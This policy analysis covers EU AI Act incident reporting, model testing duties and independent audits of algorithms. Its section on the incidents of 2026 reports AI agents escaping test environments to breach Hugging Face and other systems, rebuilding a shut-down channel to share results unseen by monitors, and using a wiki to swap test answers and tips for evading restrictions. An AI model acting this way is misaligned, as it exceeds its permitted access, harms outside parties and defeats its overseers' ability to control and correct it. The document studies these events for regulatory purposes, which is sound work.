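Once reports start to arrive, people will want to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues explain why a count cannot answer this. The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use a system (the exposure), how often each use causes harm, and what share of the harm someone records:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share recorded.

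Suppose reports of harm from a system rise from 20 to 60 in a year. If use of the system doubled and the share of harms reported rose from 10% to 20%, an unchanged system would have produced 80 reports. Harm per use has therefore fallen by a quarter, even though the number of reports has tripled.

The two main public databases of AI incidents differ greatly in size. When Mengesha and colleagues looked, the AI Incident Database contained 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD's software groups news articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an event can appear as a new incident. Both databases rely mostly on the news, which favours dramatic events reported in English, so they are probably more likely to include a chatbot scandal than a credit model that quietly penalises certain postcodes.

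Analysts using the framework define the harm precisely, estimate harm and exposure in two periods, and then classify the trend. The trend is "escalating" if exposure and harm per use are both rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each use is more harmful, and "receding" if neither is getting worse. If the data are too weak, analysts do not classify the trend.

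Mengesha and colleagues tried this on conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and counted those in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. In the OECD's monitor they rose from 8 to 77, but removing duplicates and general articles left 1 individual case in 2024 and 3 in 2025.

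Using other sources, they estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of about 4 million such conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of about 12 million in 2025. The share of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%, while their number rose by two thirds. The researchers classified the trend as mitigating, with a weight of only 59% once they allowed for uncertainty. This label is easy to misread as good news, and they stress that it should always appear alongside the absolute numbers.

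The estimates depend heavily on data from one company. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's figure for the share of its users who show signs of suicidal planning, along with its own assessments of how well its models respond, and applied both to every chatbot. OpenAI published the share of users in October 2025, but they applied it to the whole of both years. If other companies' chatbots improved less than ChatGPT, the fall in harm per conversation could be much smaller. Unlike a raw count, the method makes such assumptions visible, but it can't replace data that companies have not released.

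The EU will face the same problem. Reports under Article 73 will probably increase in 2028 and 2029 simply because new systems replace exempt ones and more providers learn about the duty. Authorities could prepare by asking each provider how many decisions its system makes in a year, which providers should be able to answer easily from their logs. Authorities could then see that ten reports from a system that ranks 5,000 applicants represent a much higher rate than ten from one that ranks 5 million.

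Authorities would also need to agree on what to count. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with what incident reports are for, who should monitor a system when several companies hold part of the evidence, and how to keep useful records without invading users' privacy. The Commission's template asks for an incident's start and end dates but does not define whether it ends when the provider fixes the system or when the harm stops. If 300 employers use the same software that is biased against women, an authority could record one incident, 300, or one for each woman who lost a place on a shortlist.

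## General-purpose models: testing and incident duties in force, and the cases of 2026

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report incidents since 2 August 2025, while providers of high-risk systems need not do so until December 2027 at the earliest. Because general-purpose models have no single use, the Act classifies them by capability and reserves the heaviest duties for those with "systemic risk". These are roughly the models that are as capable as the most advanced ones and whose faults could spread through every product built on them. The usual threshold, according to the trade news site PPC Land, is 10²⁵ calculations during training.

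The duties have the same transition dates as the training-data summaries (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), so the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. By then, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. The incidents of that year became the first test of AI incident reporting under the Act.

### What Article 55 requires

Providers of models with systemic risk must do four things under Article 55:

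- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack and theft.

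The article does not specify a test, a pass mark or a number of days. Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted.

A company that signs this chapter must first write a safety framework that explains how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each risk, it normally defines measurable levels based on what the model can do, and describes the safeguards each level requires. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached. Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers; and loss of human control over a model. If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before it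 continues developing, selling or using the model.

The company then applies the framework to a particular model and sends the AI Office a model report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify the claim that the risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which prevents the company from picking only examples that make the model look safe. The public gets at most a summary of the report.

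Independent external evaluators must normally assess the model too. The company can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must explain why in its report. After release, it must usually give external evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

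The Code also divides responsibility for risk inside the company. In one arrangement that satisfies it, a board committee oversees the risks, the head of research or product manages them, an executive with no research or product role monitors them, and an internal auditor checks the process for the board. An inspector could check much of this from an organisation chart. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study published in October, describes this division of responsibility as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification and adds a detailed checklist.

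Like the CV-sorting company that could set its own pass mark for bias, model providers choose the risk levels, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office therefore enforces the rules against definitions that the providers largely wrote, and proposes a public list that would disclose these choices without dictating them. The Code already requires signatories to justify their risk levels and to keep track of key decisions in case the AI Office asks. The office may therefore be able to see more than Martino Lena suggests, but outsiders would still have trouble comparing companies' choices.

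### The Code's legal status

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can demonstrate compliance through a code assessed as adequate or by other adequate means. The Commission and the member states' AI Board found the Code adequate, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta declined, but it still has the same four duties and must demonstrate compliance by other means.

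Signatories can offer their adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office may find it insufficient. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and under Article 55(2) only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity. The Commission can give a code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, but even that would not create a presumption.

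The Act is right to make this distinction, because the companies helped draft the Code and it did not go through the review that a standard undergoes before it is cited. Even so, the AI Office will probably judge signatories by the Code, and the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine. The Code is still soft guidance, since nobody can be made to sign it. But a signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines would find it hard to argue that it had met its binding duty to report "without undue delay".

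### Reporting deadlines

The Code sets the deadline by the type of harm to which the model directly or indirectly led.

| Harm | Latest time for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

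The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The first report describes the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the company's response. If some of this information is not yet available, the company notes what is missing and files anyway. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

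Three of the four deadlines match those for high-risk systems. The fourth, which gives five days to report cybersecurity breaches, has no equivalent for high-risk systems and mattered most in 2026.

The European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The law firm act legal says such a form should have a field showing whether a report is the first, an update or the last. A bigger gap is the lack of detailed guidance on what counts as serious. The Commission's draft guidance on incidents covers high-risk systems but not the duty for general-purpose models.

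Signatories must consider near misses when they review their frameworks and model reports, but they do not have to report the near misses by a fixed deadline.

### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had contained the attack and informed law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. During testing, the models had left their test environment and got into part of Hugging Face's live infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. No customer data was stolen, according to the OECD's *OpenAI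 AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also notified the AI Office.

OpenAI had an earlier warning. Its staff described the incident at a security conference in August, and Küsters summarises their account in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI had found copies of its models sharing results with one another during tests and had shut down the channel they were using. A model that was still running rebuilt the channel within two days, and the renewed activity eventually led to Hugging Face. The monitoring meant to catch such behaviour missed the renewed activity, which came to light about two months later because of an unrelated outage. The first discovery looks like a near miss, for which the Code sets no reporting deadline.

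The next case came out on 4 September, when outside researchers reported that thousands of OpenAI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, in the spring. The agents left about 18,000 messages, swapping answers to test questions and tips for evading their restrictions, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company said anything, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that it confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it. The company had treated the takeover as misalignment, meaning that the models behaved in ways their makers did not intend, rather than as a security incident, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

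On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had sent a report on the wiki (Reuters, *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). He did not disclose when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, however, states that OpenAI did not report the incident. Reuters and AFP both quote Regnier by name, so their version is probably right.

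Euractiv reports mainly on a third incident, at RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, partly by trying to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used it for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. The Commission confirmed that it had received no formal report.

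Other companies had similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems in a test. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls this the first enforcement test of the rules.

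Outsiders played a large part in exposing all three OpenAI incidents. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion, and independent researchers uncovered the other two. A duty to report does little if the provider does not notice the incident or decides that it does not count. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

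The public also cannot check whether OpenAI filed the wiki report on time. If the company waited more than 15 days after learning of the incident, it missed even the longest of the Code's deadlines, assuming that one of them applied. The AI Office knows when the report arrived and can ask when OpenAI learned of the incident. The Commission could publish the dates of such reports without revealing anything about how a model works.

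### Does the duty cover unreleased models?

OpenAI's report on the July incident does not show that it was required to file one, because a company may notify the authorities out of caution. Lawyers disagree about whether the report was required. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable but think future ones may not be. Küsters, of the think tank cep, concludes that the incident probably fell outside the reporting duty.

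Küsters reads the duty as applying to providers of models already on the market. The Act's definitions support this, because they exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and describe a provider as someone who places a model on the market. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the July breach was an internal research model that it never released, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. On a literal reading, the Act does not treat that model as a general-purpose model.

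The opposite reading relies on the Act's purpose. Under Recital 115, providers should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", and most development takes place before release. Providers must notify the Commission while they are still developing a model with systemic risk. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce risks runs from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, and the Code has a similar provision on reporting. But a recital cannot override a definition in an article. The Commission's guidelines on these models are not binding either, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

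The argument from purpose is strong for a model that a company is preparing to release, since it would be absurd for the company to escape the duty because its model attacked someone a week before the launch. The argument is much weaker for a research model that the company never means to sell. But nobody may be able to tell the two apart when the incident happens. A company whose model breaks into a server in March may not decide whether to release it until June, long after a five-day deadline has passed.

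The July incident may fall under the duty anyway because the OECD names GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved. The European Digital SME Alliance notes that this model has been released and is available in Europe. MLex (2026) describes the models as unreleased, which fits the main one but apparently not GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Commission has suggested another route, telling MLex that a company's internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. Recital 97 gives this some support, because it exempts a company's own model only if the use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A security test would normally meet those conditions, so the Commission would have to explain why a failed test does not. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped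 negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging case by case "is not enough for legal certainty".

### The research exemption

Even if the reporting duty can cover an unreleased model, the Act may not apply to the incident at all, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. Küsters also relies on this exemption, since OpenAI was running an internal evaluation. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the July test did extend into the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory, meant to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose, and OpenAI had not planned such a trial.

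A better objection is that the exemption covers only the testing, and the evaluation OpenAI designed did not include breaking into Hugging Face. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. OpenAI could reply that its models broke in to find the answers to the test, which makes the attack an unwelcome part of the test. That reply is hard to accept, because a test is no longer a private experiment once it has left the controlled environment and harmed someone outside it.

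No court has ruled on any of this. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can act against a model before its release. The Act is product legislation, and its central concepts assume that a company has put a product on the market. But the exemption covers only testing before release, so it would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale when the test took place.

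### Was the harm serious?

The reporting duties for models and for high-risk systems use the same definition of a serious incident, and the July breach does not clearly fit any of its categories. Hugging Face contained the attack, so it would be hard to show irreversible disruption even if the platform counts as critical infrastructure. The cost of investigating and repairing the damage might count as serious harm to property, but the Act sets no threshold.

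The Code's five-day deadline fits much better because it expressly includes cyberattacks. But the Act's definitions prevail where the two differ, and the Act's list of harms does not include cybersecurity breaches. A signatory could therefore argue that it has to report a breach only if one of the listed harms follows. That would leave the five-day category with little purpose, so the more natural reading is that signatories agreed to report serious breaches whether or not a listed harm follows. Meta did not sign the Code and could rely on the Act's narrower list.

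The wiki is a harder case. The agents filled a dormant site with messages, but nobody has shown measurable harm, and TNW points out that the Code has no obvious deadline for such behaviour. The incident was still alarming because the agents were helping one another evade the limits meant to contain them. Euractiv infers from the missing reports that OpenAI may be reading "serious" rather narrowly.

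Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, find the same weakness in the definition itself. It requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights, and a developer often cannot see harm outside its own systems. They propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Under one, a developer's loss of control over a model, or the model's theft, triggers immediate escalation even without confirmed harm.

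They tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five warranted escalation, two a lower-level alert and three no international response. An incident in which an autonomous agent acted against its developer's aims warranted only an alert, so even criteria designed to cover loss of control may not rank such cases highly. The researchers were also testing their own framework, and ten incidents are too few to show how often it would miss something.

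Their paper also describes a kind of harm that the duty is likely to miss. OpenAI reports that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The Code covers serious harm to mental health, but individual conversations may not reach that level, and the incident has no start date. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which measure their usual fraud losses and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. Similarly, a provider could report when the share of harmful conversations rises abnormally. Companies would first have to agree on what to measure, because each currently uses its own categories.

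The July incident was probably reportable, because a released model took part and the five-day deadline covers attacks on another company's live systems. If only an internal research model had been involved, Küsters' reading would be stronger, and a company could lawfully have left the same attack unreported.

### A simpler trigger

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the worst incidents, which the EU does not require, and some legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Küsters makes a similar point by comparing AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. In California, officials said the Hugging Face incident did not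 meet the state's reporting threshold.

A duty to report every near miss would be difficult to apply because developers provoke misbehaviour on purpose. A safety team might see a model try to deceive it hundreds of times in a week, often because the test was designed to elicit deception. A narrower rule would work better. It could require companies to report whenever a model acts on a computer system outside the company without permission, even if the model is not on the market or no one can show harm. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify, as would Anthropic's four cases. The wiki case would qualify only if the rule also covered agents that use outside systems against their instructions, since anyone may edit the wiki. The RubyGems case would qualify if the researchers are right about the attempted exploit.

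Revising the Code would be the quickest way to introduce such a rule, but the rule would then bind only companies that sign the Code. The legislators would have to amend Article 55 to cover Meta as well. The AI Office could often check compliance from a company's network logs, without first deciding how serious the harm was.

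## Independent audit: what it requires and what mandatory audits have achieved

Network logs can show whether a company's model attacked an outside server, but they are of little use to the public if only the company reads them. An audit, in the strict sense, is a judgement by someone independent, based on evidence, of whether something meets a stated criterion. People also use the word for several related activities, so a law that requires an "audit" may produce one of those instead.

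| Activity | Question it answers | Example with the CV-sorting software |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Does it meet this criterion? | An outside firm recalculates the shortlisting rates and decides whether the ratio reached the required 0.8 |
| Evaluation | How does it perform? | Researchers report that the software accepts 80% of qualified applicants |
| Inspection | Is anything wrong here? | An authority visits the provider after a complaint |
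| Certification | Does the holder deserve this certificate? | A certifier approves the company's management system for three years |
| Impact assessment | What could happen to people if we use it? | A council writes down which applicants the software might disadvantage |

These activities overlap. A certifier audits a company before issuing a certificate, and an auditor may run an evaluation to get evidence. But an evaluation produces a verdict only if somebody has set a pass mark. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, wrote in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

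In a first-party audit, a company's own staff check its work, ideally staff who did not build the system. In a second-party audit, a customer checks its supplier, as when a large employer sends its data scientists to the firm that sells it CV-sorting software. A third-party auditor belongs to neither side, although the company under audit often chooses and pays the auditor. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to trust internal audits, partly because companies rarely publish the results. But internal auditors can stop a release before anyone gets hurt, whereas outside auditors often arrive after the system is in use.

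### Six conditions for a meaningful audit

A meaningful audit needs a criterion, access, independence, competence, publication and consequences. An audit that lacks even one of them can go badly wrong.

An audit needs a criterion, because people can agree on every number and still disagree about the result. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher-risk, against 23% of white defendants. Verma and colleagues treat this as an audit that revealed systemic racial bias. The developer replied that a high rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both sides had their numbers roughly right. The two measures conflict when the groups reoffend at different rates, and nobody had decided beforehand which measure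 the courts should require. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that auditors of algorithms work more like financial auditors, who start from existing criteria.

An auditor without access can judge only what the company chose to share. If the CV-sorting company ran ten bias tests and handed over only the best three, the auditor could confirm that it ran those three correctly and still miss the bias.

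An auditor's independence depends mostly on whether it can report bad results without losing business. A firm that earns a third of its income from one client, or hopes to sell that client consulting work next year, will be more inclined to interpret a doubtful result in the client's favour. Auditors also need to be competent, because an honest auditor can still miss errors. For example, if some training CVs have ended up in the test set by accident, the software will do very well on them, and an auditor who doesn't think to look for duplicates will confirm the score.

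If an audit report stays private, a company that dislikes it can ignore it and hire another auditor. Even after publishing a bad report, the company can carry on as before unless the report has consequences. Publicity sometimes creates those consequences, as it did in the case discussed in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used an algorithm to choose which students to check for misuse of grants. Audits found that DUO had checked students with a migration background disproportionately often. The Dutch government apologised in 2024 and later agreed to compensate students.

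### What auditors can learn at each level of access

An auditor with the least access can only query a system, which means sending it inputs and reading the outputs. For the CV-sorting software, the auditor could submit 1,000 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Suppose the decisions differ for 30 of the pairs, and in 22 of these the software accepts only the CV with the man's name. If the names made no systematic difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time, so the auditor would have fairly good evidence of bias without seeing any code. Querying can also expose failures that no fairness measure would catch. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions only in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English.

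Swapping names will not detect bias that works through other parts of a CV, such as a career break to look after children. The auditor also can't tell from the outputs how the software treats real applicants, or whether the test account runs the same version that customers use.

Access to documents and data fills several of these gaps. The auditor can calculate results for real applicants, compare those who had career breaks with those who did not, trace the labels to the people who assigned them, and find tests that the company ran but did not mention. But documents can be mistaken or misleading. In the PIP implant scandal, the certifier saw orderly paperwork, but the implants contained the wrong silicone. An auditor who also has access to the live system can repeat a recorded test on it and check whether the results match.

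An auditor with access to a model's internals can examine its parameters and its activity while it produces an answer. This might reveal that the model infers ethnicity from postcodes, or detects when someone is testing it. But researchers can still interpret only part of what happens inside a large model, so an audit that finds no problem is only weak evidence that none exists. Few people can do this work, and companies are reluctant to let outsiders near the parameters because anyone who copied them would have the product.

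Auditors need information about more than the model itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it and how staff respond to a worrying alert. It argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo earns its income by testing models for covert misbehaviour and has an interest in deeper access, but the incident supports its argument, because OpenAI had not released the main model involved and a pre-release test would never have reached it.

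### Where the AI Act requires an outside audit

The AI Act requires outside audits in only a few situations. Notified bodies assess some biometric systems and most AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, while providers of software for hiring, exams, credit or border control assess their own systems. Article 43 leaves hiring and education systems to the provider's internal control, although Verma and colleagues give the impression that notified bodies evaluate them too.

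The Act does not specify who must evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Code of Practice's commitment to use independent evaluators applies only to companies that signed its safety chapter.

The Act therefore does not require annual independent audits of whether hiring software discriminates. New York City has required such audits since July 2023, and the EU requires annual independent audits of large online platforms.

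### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that screen job applicants or employees up for promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit results on its website and notify candidates. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and the impact ratios between the groups.

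The law sets no minimum ratio. If a tool shortlists black applicants at a third of the rate of white applicants, the employer satisfies the audit requirement by publishing that figure, even though it may well have broken discrimination law. The city's "bias audit" is strictly an evaluation with compulsory publication, since the auditor measures the tool and nobody has to decide whether it passed.

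Auditors also have a lot of freedom in how they measure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the city's rules let the auditor, or some future standards body, decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if the summary discloses this. They may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an audit covering 10,000 applicants could leave out a group of 199. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the data requirements, the coverage of demographic groups and the reliability of the data among the law's practical problems. They work for an audit firm that has built software for these audits, so they have both direct experience of the problems and a commercial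 interest.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen audits in the law's first six months. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for these documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices from 13.

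Many employers may be obeying the law without an audit, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that gives the software's ranking 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and references 20% therefore does not need an audit, because the ranking does not outweigh the interview. Only the employer knows the weights, and it does not have to tell anyone that it considers itself exempt.

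An employer that has posted nothing may use no such tool, may use one that falls outside the definition, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and stress that a missing report does not prove a breach. Employers also have a reason to conclude that their tools fall outside the definition. A rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.5 as evidence in court, while an employer that publishes nothing faces no consequences unless the city investigates. The AI Act closes this particular loophole, because leaving the final decision to a recruiter does not take hiring software off the high-risk list.

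The city has not investigated very well. The New York State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and in December 2025 called its system "ineffective". DLA Piper summarises the findings:

- The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached it.
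- It reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff went through the same set and found at least 17 potential problems.
- In those reviews the department's staff did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

Relying on complaints was a poor strategy even with a working hotline, because applicants often don't know that software screened them. Weak sanctions don't explain the result either, since the city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The department has accepted most of the recommendations and plans to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

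Closer reading of published audits will not identify employers that publish none. A better rule would require every employer above a certain size to file a short yearly statement of whether it uses software to screen people and, if it thinks its tool is exempt, why. It would be much easier to prove that such a statement was false than to prove how much weight a recruiter gave a ranking. The EU similarly requires providers that claim an exemption to register.

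With so few audits in public, nobody can say whether hiring tools in the city have become fairer since 2023.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, gives companies much less control over whether they are covered. The Commission designates the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors can demand data and enter the company's premises. They must not have sold the company services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and their fee cannot depend on the result. The company has a month to explain what it will do about the auditors' recommendations. It later publishes the report without confidential information, while the authorities receive the full text.

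The first audit reports came out in late 2024. The auditors found that platforms complied with many of the duties they examined, but several platforms received a negative overall opinion because, under the Commission's rules, failing one duty is enough to receive one. A negative opinion can therefore mean anything from a flaw in a transparency report to a failure to protect children, and readers have to read a very long report to find out which.

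Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which left the public without an independent view of the most disputed questions. A firm might understandably not want to contradict a regulator during a case.

In 2021, before the first audit began, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned that platforms could capture the auditors they choose and pay. The ban on fees that depend on the result helps only a little, because an auditor can still lose next year's contract. The legal scholar Daphne Keller argued in 2024 that audits favour what auditors can count, so platforms may standardise their decisions about speech to make compliance easier to demonstrate.

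Platform audits have the same problem with criteria. Platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to elections or to minors, but auditors have often had to work with definitions and benchmarks that the platform supplied. This puts them in much the same position as someone auditing CV-sorting software against the provider's own pass mark. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* describes two other common difficulties for auditors of algorithms, restricted access to data and disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

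Even so, the Digital Services Act avoids New York's worst problem. Everyone knows which companies owe a report, so a missing one is obvious.

### Rules for certifiers

Neither law created a licensed profession of algorithm auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, sets rules only for the certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the voluntary standard for AI management systems. The rules cover what the certifiers' auditors must know about AI, how to calculate the time an audit needs, and how to handle conflicts of interest. A national accreditation body can check whether a certifier follows them.

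This should make certificates more consistent, since certifiers previously had only general rules that did not set out what an auditor of AI management should know. A certificate still covers the company's management of AI rather than its products, and the company still chooses and pays the certifier.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026 two AI companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises, though no law required it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment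 teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its terms are not comparable to employee-level access, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. He also thinks Goodfire's part, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

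| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
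| Other limits on publishing | No veto for Anthropic | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | Nothing based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether findings depended on it | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected the conclusions | How redactions and refused attestations affected the conclusions |

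The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most. If Transluce found that an unreleased research model tended to break out of its test environment, as the model behind the Hugging Face breach did, it could not tell the public. The finding would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives Transluce's full report. This provides some oversight, but the committee is part of the organisation under assessment. The restriction may be easier to defend in a six-week pilot, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

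METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know its conclusions and roughly how much of the supporting evidence is hidden, but they can't check the reasoning.

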